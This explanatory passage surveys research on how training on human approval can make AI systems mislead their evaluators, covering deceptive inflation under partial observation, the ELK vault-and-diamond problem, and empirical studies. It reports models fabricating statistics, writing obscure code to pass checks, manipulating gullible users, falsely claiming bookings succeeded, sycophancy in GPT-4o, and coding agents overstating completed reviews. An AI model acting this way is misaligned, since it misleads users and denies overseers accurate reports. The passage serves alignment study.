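Suppose the assistant installs graphics drivers, which is worth 1, and can then try to install CUDA. Success adds 10 and failure subtracts 5. The assistant can also add an instruction that discards error messages, which would hide a failure and make it one point worse for the user. The total return is therefore 11 for success, −4 for a visible failure, −5 for a hidden failure and 1 for stopping after the drivers.

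A success appears in the log either way. A hidden failure, however, leaves the same log as stopping after the drivers, with no mention of CUDA. If the user sees this log and puts the probability of a hidden failure at h, they value it at

(1 − h) × 1 + h × (−5) = 1 − 6h.

Hiding a failure looks better than showing it if 1 − 6h > −4, or h < 5/6. If the penalty for hiding is r points instead of one, the threshold is 5/(5 + r).

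If the installation works half the time and h is also one half, the scores are:

| Policy | True score | Estimated score | Ē⁺ | Ē⁻ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Install, show errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Install, hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Stop after the drivers | 1 | −2 | 0 | 3 |

RLHF selects the policy that hides errors, which is deceptive inflation. This can happen even when the user is suspicious. Someone who is 80% sure that a silent log conceals a failure still values that log at −3.8, slightly above the −4 they give a failure they can see.

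Greater suspicion can instead cause overjustification. Suppose the installation works only 10% of the time, so the assistant should stop after installing the drivers. A user with h = 0.9 values the silent log at −4.4, because they think it probably hides a failure. Trying to install CUDA and showing any errors has an estimated score of 0.1 × 11 + 0.9 × (−4) = −2.5, so RLHF selects that policy. The assistant then attempts an installation that will probably fail, just to show that it isn't hiding anything, and this lowers the true score from 1 to −2.5.

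RLHF would not select stopping in this case, however suspicious the evaluator is. An assistant that tries the installation with errors hidden produces either the same log as stopping or a visible success, so its estimated score is always higher than that of stopping.

### Needless detail for a skeptical person

In the second example, the assistant installs the programming language Python and can then try to install NumPy, a library for numerical work. By default the log shows only errors, so a successful NumPy installation leaves no message. With a verbose setting, a success produces a long message that the user would prefer not to read. The return for a quiet success is 5 more than for stopping after Python, for a verbose success 4 more, and for a failure 1 less.

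A quiet success leaves the same log as stopping. A user who sees this log and puts the probability of a quiet success at d values it at 5d. If the installation works half the time, the scores are:

| Policy | True score | Estimated score, d = 0.1 | Estimated score, d = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install quietly | 2 | −0.25 | 1.75 |
| Install with verbose log | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Stop after Python | 0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |

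RLHF selects the verbose log when the user is skeptical, so the assistant gives up half a point of true value to show that it did the work. When the user is trusting, RLHF selects stopping, and the assistant gets credit for an installation it never tried. The selected policy changes at d = 0.3, where 5d equals 1.5. Installing quietly is the best policy, but RLHF never selects it because stopping produces the same log as a quiet success without the risk of a visible error.

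The trusting case also shows that "overjustification" is a slightly misleading name. The assistant that stops meets the definitions of both deceptive inflation and overjustification. It meets the second because Ē⁻ falls from 0.25 to 0 and the true score falls too, even though the assistant has not justified anything to anyone.

Lang and colleagues checked these thresholds by training reward models on the choices of a simulated person, with various penalties and beliefs. In the CUDA task, the selected policy changed exactly where the formula predicts. In the NumPy task, it matched the prediction in all but four settings.

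People can't, in general, avoid these problems by choosing differently, as another of their examples shows. Outcomes b and c look identical to a person, while a looks different, and an action that aims at c sometimes produces a. If the person's choices favor the appearance that b and c share, RLHF selects the action that always produces b. If they favor a, RLHF selects a. It never favors the action that aims at c, even if c is by far the best outcome.

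The model simplifies real life, mostly in ways that make it optimistic. People are less consistent than its formula for their choices assumes. Observations in the model also depend only on the state of the world, so it doesn't cover an assistant that writes its own report and can lie in it. *RLHS* (2025) points out that the model ignores what users do after the interaction ends. For example, someone who wrongly believes that CUDA is working may plan a week of experiments around it.

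### What feedback reveals when designers know the beliefs

Part of the problem is that standard RLHF interprets people's choices with the wrong formula. But even if designers used the right formula and knew the belief matrix B exactly, they could infer only B·G from the choices, up to a constant. Different return functions G can produce the same B·G, and no number of comparisons can distinguish them.

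Let G′ be the difference between two such functions, ignoring the constant. It must satisfy two conditions:

- **B·G′ = 0.** Whatever the person sees, G′ averages to zero under their beliefs. The set of all functions with this property is the *kernel* of B, written ker B.
- **G′ = Γ·R′ for some rewards R′.** Here Γ is the matrix that turns rewards for states into returns for trajectories by adding them up. The set of all return functions it can produce is its *image*, written im Γ.

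Lang and colleagues call the overlap of these two sets, ker B ∩ im Γ, the *ambiguity*. They prove that a return function G̃ fits all of the person's choices if and only if

G̃ = G + G′ + c,

where G′ is in the ambiguity and c is a constant. In words, the ambiguity contains every change to a person's values that would cancel out in every judgment they make. If it contains only zero, the choices determine G up to a constant.

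The ambiguity remains in the CUDA example. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant turned off error messages. Suppose the user thinks the two cases are equally likely. Both have a return of 11, so the user values the log at 11. A return function that assigns 111 to success with error messages off and −89 to success with them on also averages 11, so it fits the user's choices perfectly, but an assistant trained on it would always turn off error messages.

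In the NumPy example the ambiguity does vanish, even though the silent log could mean a quiet success or no attempt. A similar trade between the two would be noticed, because the return for stopping after Python follows from the returns for three trajectories that the user can identify from their logs. It equals the return for installing Python and then failing to install NumPy, minus the return for failing to install NumPy without Python, plus the return for doing nothing. When the rewards for the individual states are added up, the other terms cancel.

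Once designers know the return for stopping, they can use the silent log to calculate the return for a quiet success. If a user with d = 0.1 values the log 0.5 more than stopping, they must value a quiet success 0.5/0.1 = 5 more than stopping. This works only because the return is a sum of separate rewards. It could fail for someone who cares about how events combine, such as a user who minds a failed NumPy installation only when Python is present.

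Noisy evidence can be less harmful than evidence that looks the same in every case. Suppose a person mistakes outcome a for outcome b, or b for a, a third of the time. If a is worth 3, b is worth 0, and the person starts out thinking them equally likely, they value what looks like a at 2 and what looks like b at 1. Twice the first number minus the second is 3, and twice the second minus the first is 0, so designers can recover both values exactly. But if two trajectories always look identical, ker B contains nonzero vectors, and only the additive structure of the rewards can remove the ambiguity.

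### A test with a simulated person

Lang and colleagues compared standard RLHF with a version that uses the correct belief matrix, in four settings where the standard method fails. They used the simulated person's exact choice probabilities as the training data.

| Task | Chance of success | Person's belief about the silent log | Standard RLHF | RLHF with the beliefs included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
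| CUDA | 50% | 50% hidden failure | Hides errors | Hides errors |
| CUDA | 10% | 90% hidden failure | Installs, shows errors | Stops (optimal) |
| NumPy | 50% | 90% quiet success | Stops | Installs quietly (optimal) |
| NumPy | 50% | 10% quiet success | Installs with verbose log | Installs quietly (optimal) |

Accounting for the partial view therefore led to the optimal policy in three of the four settings. Lang and colleagues attribute the remaining failure to the ambiguity in the CUDA task. The second row has the same ambiguity, and they attribute the success there to luck. The theory guarantees only the two NumPy results.

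Where ambiguity remains, using the correct beliefs can even do harm. Suppose actions a and b look the same and are each worth 1, while c looks different and is worth 2. Standard RLHF correctly selects c. But if the person considers a and b equally likely when they can't tell which one occurred, values of 11 for a and −9 for b fit the person's choices just as well, because they also average 1. A system that adopted those values would select a. Designers would need a safe way to choose among the return functions that fit, and the theorem doesn't provide one.

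The method does tolerate small errors in the beliefs if there is no ambiguity. Suppose the designers' belief matrix differs from the true one by at most ρ. Lang and colleagues prove that, for small enough ρ, the error in the inferred return function satisfies

‖G̃ − G‖ ≤ ρ × ‖G‖ × Q,

where the double bars measure the size of a function and Q depends only on the true beliefs. The error therefore shrinks to zero with ρ, but Q can be large when the beliefs come close to being ambiguous.

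In the NumPy task, for example, if designers think d is 0.85 when it is really 0.90, they infer that a quiet success is worth 4.5/0.85, or about 5.3, when its true value is 5. If they think d is 0.05 when it is really 0.10, they infer 0.5/0.05, or 10. The same error of five percentage points distorts the inferred value far more when the person rarely believes that the silent log means success.

### Values that behavior leaves undetermined

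*The Pointers Problem* identifies a similar limit on what we can learn from ordinary behavior. Even a perfect reasoner acts on estimates. We can't tell from their behavior how far those estimates are from the truth, or how much they value things their choices don't affect.

The happiness of the stranger in Mumbai cancels out of the person's choices, so the person would behave exactly the same if that term of the utility function were a hundred times larger or had the opposite sign. Someone who watched the person for a lifetime could not tell whether they cared deeply about the stranger, felt nothing or wished the stranger harm.

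In both cases, part of what a person values has no effect on any of their choices. This happens in the ambiguity theorem because the difference averages out under the person's beliefs, and in Wentworth's example because nothing the person can do would affect the stranger.

This gap does no harm while the person acts alone, but an AI acting for them may affect much more than they could. An AI that runs a shipping company for its user could change wages and working hours in Mumbai, and it couldn't learn from the user's past behavior how much weight to give them.

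Hypothetical questions can reveal some preferences that a person's own acts cannot. In RLHF, people compare outcomes that they did not cause, so designers could describe the stranger's life going well or badly and ask which the person prefers. But this works only if the descriptions include what matters to the person, and they can easily omit it, as the pictures that leave out a genocide do.

### Modeling what people believe an AI did

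Using the method in practice would require each person's belief matrix, because beliefs differ. It would also require a probability for every complete trajectory after every possible log, which nobody has in their head. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) instead assumes that people think in terms of *features*, such as whether code is valid or has a security flaw.

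Their model has three parts. For each feature i, λᵢ(s) is how strongly the feature is really present in trajectory s, εᵢ(o) is how strongly the person believes it is present after seeing o, and Rᵢ is how much the person values it. The true return and the person's feedback are then

G(s) = Σᵢ λᵢ(s) Rᵢ and feedback(o) = Σᵢ εᵢ(o) Rᵢ.

Designers who know ε can use the feedback to solve for R, and then combine R with λ to get the true return. This treats the feedback as a judgment of what the person thought happened. Lang and Forré mention an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand only hovered in front of the ball, and people watching a video approved because they thought the hand had grasped it. A system that accounted for this mistake could learn from their approval that people like the hand to grasp the ball.

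In another example, a person rates several pieces of code and misses a security flaw in one of them. If they don't notice a flaw in any of the other pieces either, their feedback is consistent with any value they might place on security flaws, including a positive one. A system trained on that feedback could learn to reward insecure code.

The remedy is to add one piece of code whose flaw the person notices. If they rate valid code with a visible flaw at −9 and valid code with no apparent flaw at 1, the flaw must be worth −10. The system can then correct the rating of the code whose flaw the person missed from 1 to −9, even though the person never changed their mind about it.

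Lang and Forré prove that this works whenever the true features of every trajectory are a weighted sum of the features that the person believes are present in various observations. The person can therefore misjudge many cases, but they must notice each kind of problem at least sometimes. This requirement is much weaker than seeing everything, though the result doesn't help with flaws that people never detect.

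Designers also don't need to know the person's exact features. They can use a richer model, as long as it can represent every combination of true returns and feedback that the person's own model could produce. Lang and Forré say such a model *covers* the person's. If the covering model leaves no ambiguity, it leads to the correct return function. But a richer model may leave more ambiguity than the person's own.

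They speculate that the covering model could be built from a large AI model, but they have not tested this. The AI's internal activity while it processes a full trajectory would serve as λ. For ε, designers would need a version of the AI that understands only what the person understands. A simple formula trained to predict the person's feedback from ε would then give the true return when applied to λ.

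This is easiest when the person's only limitation is missing information. Designers can then use the same AI for both roles and show it only what the person saw while it learns from the feedback. The result is close to ordinary RLHF, except that a standard reward model may read the full trajectory while learning from someone who saw only the log, and so learn to give high scores to hidden failures.

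The problem is much harder when the person sees everything but doesn't understand it, as with the missed security flaw. Lang and Forré suggest prompting the AI to think like a typical human evaluator, fine-tuning it to do so, or using an earlier, less capable version from its training. But an AI that imitates a person's answers may still represent the flaw internally. The formula would then link the person's approval to the flaw itself, and the system would again learn to reward insecure code.

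## Evidence from language models trained on human approval

Lang and colleagues' results assume unlimited comparisons and perfect optimization. Real training has neither, so researchers need experiments to find out whether rewarding approval makes models more misleading. If a reward model scores a flattering falsehood above a correction, training creates an incentive to mislead. If a model misleads people more after training than before, it has learned a misleading behavior. Neither result shows that the model aims to mislead, which would require it to choose its words because they produce false beliefs.

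The survey *AI Deception* (2025) defines a signal as deceptive if it leads the receiver to a false belief and the receiver then acts on that belief in a way that benefits the sender, regardless of the sender's aims. The survey treats *hallucination*, in which a model produces unfounded content and gains nothing from the listener's response, as a separate problem. A single false statement can look the same in both cases. Comparing a model before and after training, or under different rewards, helps distinguish them, because there is no reason to expect plain errors to become more persuasive when training rewards approval.

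### More approval without more correct answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues ran the most direct test with human judges in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They trained models with about 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. One model answered questions about long passages by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice, and another wrote Python programs. Both tasks had a way to determine correctness. Readers without a time limit had settled the right answers to the questions, and each program was checked with an average of 34 tests.

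Wen and colleagues tried two reward models for the questions. One imitated people who had judged similar arguments without a time limit, and the other imitated users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare replies from two models. They had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. People in a pilot study had checked programs similarly, writing an average of 2.4 simple tests each.

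Then 35 experienced readers and 10 engineering and computer science students judged work produced before and after training, without knowing which was which. They had three minutes for each answer or ten minutes for each program, and were paid more for accurate verdicts.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong work accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
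| Questions, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases, so nearly all of the extra approval came from evaluation error. After training with the first reward, the judges did worse than chance.

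This is fooling, and it seems to have developed from ordinary errors. Before RLHF, the question-answering model already invented evidence, but the evidence was sometimes irrelevant and the model sometimes contradicted itself. After RLHF, it made up plausible statistics and argued consistently for the wrong answer. The programming model learned to write tangled code that was hard to read, so the judges had to rely on their own tests. In one example, its program passed every test the judge wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The pre-RLHF model's program passed 58.3% of the full set, but its error was easy to find.

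A control run suggests that the reward was the cause. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models gave more correct answers, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. The judges also didn't put in less effort after training, since they spent slightly longer on the programs written then.

The experiment therefore shows a learned behavior with real human judges. The behavior fits the definition of deceptive inflation, which doesn't require intent. The judges worked under time limits and would probably have caught more errors with an hour per program.

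### Training on a thumbs-up

Companies can also train models on ratings from the people who use them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues simulated this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) by having language models play the users and give each conversation a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training.

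In one setting, a user asks for a booking, but the booking tool fails with an error the user can't see. Simulated users tended to give bad ratings when the model mentioned the error. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, which is fooling, or to carry on as if it had never tried to book, which is blinding. It also learned to talk users out of the trip, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. This tactic influences what the user wants as well as what the user believes.

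In another setting, users told a therapy chatbot about urges, such as wanting to use drugs. Williams and colleagues made some of these users gullible, so that they approved when the chatbot encouraged the urge. Even when only 2% of users were gullible, the model learned to recognize them and encourage their urges, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This model did not differ from the original on standard tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxic language.

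Williams and colleagues then used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This reduced harmful behavior in some settings. In the booking task, the filtering stopped the lies, but the model instead learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to detect.

Williams and colleagues also let a trained model write private reasoning before it replied. The reasoning differed between gullible and independent versions of the same user. It often expressed a willingness to manipulate the gullible one, and nearly always justified this as being for the user's own good. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing an aim. But a model's written reasoning may not be what produces its answer, and the researchers draw no firm conclusion from it.

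The main weakness is that the researchers designed the simulated users to reward bad behavior. The study shows what a model can learn if some users respond this way, but not how many real users do.

### What listeners end up believing

A listener can come away misled even if every sentence was true. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, therefore measure deception by its effect on the listener. Suppose a conversation concerns several facts, each true (φᵢ = 1) or false (φᵢ = 0), and the listener gives fact i a probability of bᵢ. After n statements by the speaker, the *belief misalignment* is

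(1/n) × (Σᵢ |φᵢ − bᵢ(after)| − Σᵢ |φᵢ − bᵢ(before)|).

If a house has no garage, and two statements by the seller raise the buyer's probability of a garage from 0.5 to 0.9, the result is 0.4/2 = 0.2. Unlike evaluation error, this measure counts beliefs that are too pessimistic as well as too favorable. It is less sensitive to blinding, because a seller who never mentions the missing garage may leave the buyer's belief at 0.5, which adds nothing to the score.

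Language models played both parts in four kinds of conversation, and a model also estimated the listener's beliefs. To check the belief misalignment measure, 20 people rated 60 of the dialogues for deceptiveness. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.79 with belief misalignment, higher than with any of the four other measures. The table compares base models, trained only to predict text, with versions of the same models tuned to follow instructions. Scores are rescaled from 0 to 1, and higher scores are worse.

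| Conversation | Llama 3.1 8B, base and tuned | Llama 3.1 70B, base and tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Selling a house | 0.37, 0.49 | 0.20, 0.67 |
| Nutrition advice | 0.44, 0.13 | 0.52, 0.33 |
| Charity appeal | 0.66, 0.50 | 0.60, 0.52 |
| Bargaining over items | 0.33, 0.16 | 0.31, 0.31 |

The tuned models misled listeners more when selling a house and less when giving nutrition advice or asking for donations. Abdulhai and colleagues write that tuned models often became more deceptive in bargaining too, but these scores don't support that. They also describe the difference as an effect of RLHF, which the comparison can't establish because instruction tuning combines several methods. A base model may mislead buyers less because it is bad at selling. The house sale is an example of fooling, but the listener was simulated and there is no clear link to approval.

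*Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) measured the beliefs of human novices before and after they used either a more or a less sycophantic chatbot. The less sycophantic one turned more of their wrong beliefs into neutral or correct ones. Much of the harm from sycophancy may therefore come from mistakes that the chatbot leaves uncorrected.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) argues that even a Bayesian reasoner can end up with beliefs far from reality after receiving confirming evidence from a sycophantic chatbot. In its experiment, people worked with an AI agent to discover a hidden rule. Someone who takes a chatbot's agreement as evidence has no arrow in their world model from their own opinion to the chatbot's reply. The parent who doesn't know about the cold water makes the same mistake. Both studies show how sycophancy affects people, but neither tests whether approval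 training causes sycophancy.

### The GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model. The update made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Before the release, the results of the company's standard tests generally looked good, but none of the tests was specifically for sycophancy. The few users in a trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive response from users.

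User approval was therefore both part of the training reward and a reason to release the model. A trial that measures whether users like a model can't show whether the model has learned to please them by giving less accurate answers.

The GPT‑4o case is the only one here in which the public used a model trained partly on users' ratings. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. It also said, in a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The case is weak evidence about causes because OpenAI changed several things at once, published no measurements and said only that user ratings had likely amplified the shift. It shows a learned behavior with a plausible incentive behind it. When the model praised a bad idea, it misled the user about the idea's quality, but nothing in OpenAI's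 account suggests that the model was trying to do so.

### How much sycophancy comes from approval

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training on a reward makes a model agree more often with a user's false belief. Suppose the original model agrees with probability p. Idealized RLHF multiplies the probability of each response by e^(βr) and then rescales, where r is the response's reward and β is the strength of the training. If the average multiplier is m₁ for responses that agree and m₀ for responses that correct the user, the new probability of agreeing is

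p m₁ / (p m₁ + (1 − p) m₀).

This is higher than p exactly when m₁ is greater than m₀. If p is 0.2, training raises it to about 0.33 when m₁ is twice m₀ and lowers it to about 0.11 when m₁ is half of m₀. A model that almost never agrees with the false belief changes little in either case.

To see whether reward models more often favor agreeing with a user's mistake or correcting it, Shapira and colleagues took questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions, so the reward models favored correction on most of them. They then had a model write several responses to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more responses made the result more sycophantic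 on the questions where agreement had scored higher, and less sycophantic on the others.

Human preferences also favor agreement only weakly. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, graded examples from three large collections of human comparisons between responses. The preferred response was more agreeable than the alternative more often than it was less agreeable, by 10.6 percentage points in one collection, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, whose raters came from five countries. The difference was often largest where the user was right and agreeing was therefore appropriate.

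Some cases are worse than the averages. When users made invalid claims about morality or relationships, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but −2.3 in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the results weaken the simple explanation that models learn to flatter because people prefer agreement. That seems fair, but a small preference can still matter because stronger training amplifies it.

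They also found a larger effect that needs no further training. Putting a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 points across 14 models. By comparison, training a small model with an automated judge that emphasized values such as empathy raised it by 3 points relative to training with a judge that played them down. An AI graded all of these tests.

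Sycophancy can also appear before models are trained on human preferences. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of open models, mostly with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from different stages of training. When a prompt included a remark like "I think the answer is B", even base models shifted toward B. The base models also gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger who was usually wrong. Training on approval can't explain this, since base models have learned only from text.

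The results were different when Yao and colleagues objected to a model's correct answer by replying, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The base models they could test mostly kept their answers. The released models dropped more than half of the correct answers they held least firmly, and between 6% and 52% of those they held most firmly.

But this behavior was already present after *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Later preference training reduced it in one family of models, Tülu-3, and increased it in another, OLMo-2. An incentive to win approval therefore can't be the only reason these models learned to give in. They abandoned correct answers even though no reward was at stake in the test, which is closer to plain error than to fooling.

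### Agents that overstate their work

AI agents now carry out long tasks and then report on them, often to people who read only the report. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) collected claims from such reports that contradicted the record of the agent's work. Of these claims, 235 (69%) overstated the agent's success. In one case, which could be an honest mistake, an agent passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had uploaded its changes to the wrong place, so the requested update never received them.

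Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked 12 models to review collections of files, such as the code of a payments service, and to explain how they had decided what to cover. All the files fitted within the amount of text each model could take in at once, which makes failing to read them harder to excuse. The researchers checked the record of each run to see whether the agent had read at least one distinctive line from every file. In 774 of 1,140 runs (68%), the agent had not.

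An agent that skipped files could claim to have reviewed everything (fooling), not mention the skipped files (blinding), or admit skipping them. A separate model compared each report with the record and sorted it into one of these three categories.

| Model | Incomplete reviews | Of these, claimed to be complete | Gap not mentioned | Gap admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 59% | 0% | 41% |
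| Claude Fable 5 | 53% | 74% | 2% | 25% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59% | 58% | 37% | 5% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82% | 10% | 66% | 24% |
| All 12 models | 68% | 53% | 28% | 20% |

Silence and false claims can substitute for each other. Grok-4.6 usually kept quiet and rarely made a false claim, while Claude Opus 5 usually made a false claim and never kept quiet. A test that counted only false claims would have greatly overstated Grok-4.6's honesty.

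Smyth and colleagues planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects, compared with 32% for agents that opened every file. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed 77%, but their users knew not to rely on it.

More capable models were no more honest about incomplete reviews. In another experiment with six models, requiring the agent to split the work among several copies led to more complete reviews. But when reviews were still incomplete, 83% to 100% of the reports, depending on the model, did not disclose it.

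These results show how agents behave, but not why. An agent that had lost track of its work could make the same false claim, although the record was still in its input. No person judged the reports, and Smyth and colleagues did not compare models before and after training. They suggest that training may reward a report of finished work more than an honest report of a gap. Alternatively, the training tasks may have been so easy that models always did what they reported, so the reward never distinguished doing the work from claiming it.

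Some evidence supports the first explanation. Smyth and colleagues note that OpenAI attributed false claims by its earlier model o3 to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI responded by rewarding honest admissions of failure on impossible tasks, but 94% of the incomplete reviews by the later GPT-5.6 models were still misleading.

The rates don't apply to agents' work in general. Smyth and colleagues made the tasks long and complicated because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behavior. Long, complicated tasks are also the ones where a person needs the most time to check an agent's report.

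## Eliciting latent knowledge: asking an AI what the sensors do not show

When people can't check an AI's work, they could ask the AI about it. The agents that falsely claimed to have reviewed every file still had a record of what they had opened, so the true answer was available to them. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK) is the problem of training an AI to answer such questions with what it has worked out about the world, including facts that no sensor shows. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set out the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit research group.

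### The vault and the predictor

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses the example of a vault that holds a diamond. An AI system operates the vault's defenses and tries to keep thieves out. The system's core is a *predictor*, a model that takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge how good the predicted videos look, and the system searches for actions whose videos they would approve.

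Some of these action sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. One might trap a thief, while another might swap the diamond for a fake or feed a recording to the camera. All of them lead to a video of a diamond on its pedestal, so the search does not favor the one that traps the thief.

To predict correctly that the camera will keep showing a diamond after a thief has taken the real one, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering that produces the picture. Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of knowledge, but they look for signs of it, such as a feature of the predictor's computation that reliably tracks a fact and makes the predictor more accurate.

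Christiano and colleagues therefore add a *reporter*, a second part of the model that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" If the answer is no, people can reject the plan without understanding how the trick works. More cameras would also help, but they don't want safety to depend on installing sensors faster than the AI can find ways around them.

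### Two reporters that pass the same test

People can train the reporter only on cases they understand. Christiano and colleagues suggest letting a weak AI run the vault, so that any theft or tampering is obvious, and training the reporter to match people's answers. The hope is that it will then answer correctly when a stronger AI does something nobody can follow. But at least two very different reporters would do perfectly in training:

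- The **direct translator** takes what the predictor has worked out and puts it in the person's terms. If the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and checks whether it is inside the vault.
- The **human simulator** takes only the predicted video and the actions, works out what a person who saw them would conclude, and gives that as its answer.

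| What happens | Can people label it correctly? | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays put | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | Yes | No | No |
| A thief visibly covers the camera, then takes it | Yes | No | No |
| A thief takes it behind a flawless fake video | No | No | Yes |

The reporters disagree only in the last row, which the training data can't include because people would label it wrongly. Adding more examples like the first three would not help tell the reporters apart.

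If people predictably mislabel even one case, the human simulator copies the mistake and scores better than the direct translator. Demski's labeled bridges have the same problem. Christiano and colleagues think designers could reduce such errors, for example by penalizing only answers that people are confident are wrong, or by training another AI to point out possible mistakes in the labels. They consider the tie between the two reporters the more basic problem, because it remains when every label is correct.

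### Planning on the reporter's answers

Suppose the system now scores each plan by the reporter's answers. Let O be everything the person would see, which here means the video and the list of actions, and let E_pred be an average over the predictor's own probabilities. If the reporter is a human simulator that gives the person's probabilities, the score of an action sequence a is

E_pred[ Σ_L P_valuer(L | O) U(L) | do(a) ] = E_pred[ E_valuer[U(L) | O] | do(a) ].

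This is the estimate objective, computed from the predictor's forecast rather than from what really happens. A direct translator that reports the predictor's probabilities instead gives E_pred[U(L) | do(a)], which is the predictor's estimate of the latent objective.

Suppose a safe diamond is worth 10 and a stolen one 0. Someone who sees the diamond on video is 99% sure it is safe, and someone who sees an empty pedestal is sure it is gone.

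| Plan | Predictor's probability that the diamond is safe | Score with direct translator | Score with human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock the doors and leave the camera alone | 90% | 9 | 8.9 |
| Leave the doors open and play a recording to the camera | 20% | 2 | 9.9 |

With the human simulator, the system plays the recording. The reporter adds nothing, because its answers are the person's own estimates. Christiano and colleagues also conclude that a training method restores the incentive to tamper with the sensors if it produces a human simulator.

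### Attempts to favor the direct translator

Christiano and colleagues test each proposal by looking for any case, however unlikely, in which it would fail. Such a counterexample shows that a method is not guaranteed to work, but not that it would usually fail. The Alignment Research Center invited proposals from the public in early 2022. According to its *ELK prize results*, it received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes, mostly for ideas that survived the known counterexamples and needed a new one to defeat them.

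One way to get better data is to have a trusted operator run the vault, try to fool an observer, and then label what happened. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could discover. The operator exploits one, and the observer checks three others and notices nothing. A reporter that imitates the observer would then mislabel what happened.

But training could instead produce a reporter that imitates an observer who checks all 100. This reporter would do perfectly in training and still miss an attack that relies on physics no person understands. AI assistants could teach people more physics, but the predictor might learn useful facts faster than the assistants could explain them.

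Another approach is to keep the data unchanged and penalize complexity. A human simulator must contain a whole model of how people understand the world, whereas a direct translator needs only a dictionary from the predictor's variables to the person's. The penalty favors the translator when the dictionary is short. But if the predictor grows, the dictionary may grow with it, while the person's model stays the same size.

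Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules. In their version, the predictor tracks every cell, while people see only the number of live cells in large blocks and think in terms of a few kinds of moving object. If the objects consist of enough cells, the simulator is simpler than the translator, because the translator has to store the exact pattern of cells that makes up each object, while the simulator only has to store how the objects behave.

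Penalizing computation looks more promising. The human simulator has to work out what a person would infer from the video, even to answer one question, while the direct translator can reuse the predictor's work. This advantage might disappear if the inferences in the training data are easy. Very hard inferences, such as guessing the contents of an encrypted message, may not help either, because both reporters could fail at them. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether a cleverly chosen set of questions would give the direct translator a lasting advantage.

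Designers could also use the order in which the predictor computes things. A theft happens before its effects reach the camera, so the direct translator can answer as soon as the predictor has represented the theft, while the human simulator needs the finished video. A penalty for relying on later steps should therefore favor the direct translator.

In the counterexample, a robber first rigs the camera and will steal the diamond only if nobody can ever find out. Once the camera is rigged, the predictor can predict that people will believe the diamond is safe, but it may not yet have computed whether the robber will take it. A reporter that answers "safe" at that point relies on fewer steps than one that waits for that result.

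Several proposals involve *held-out sensors*, which the predictor never has to predict. People look at these extra readings before they label the training cases, so they catch tampering that the main camera misses. But training could produce a human simulator that infers where the extra sensors are, predicts their readings, and then predicts what a person would conclude from all the readings. Designers could make this harder by keeping every mention of the sensors out of the training data, but that wouldn't rule it out, because the simulator can predict what a sensor would show without being certain that the sensor exists.

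Even unlimited sensors fail if the tampering fools all of them. Held-out sensors therefore make it harder to fool people, which is useful in practice, but they don't make the reporter answer from the predictor's knowledge.

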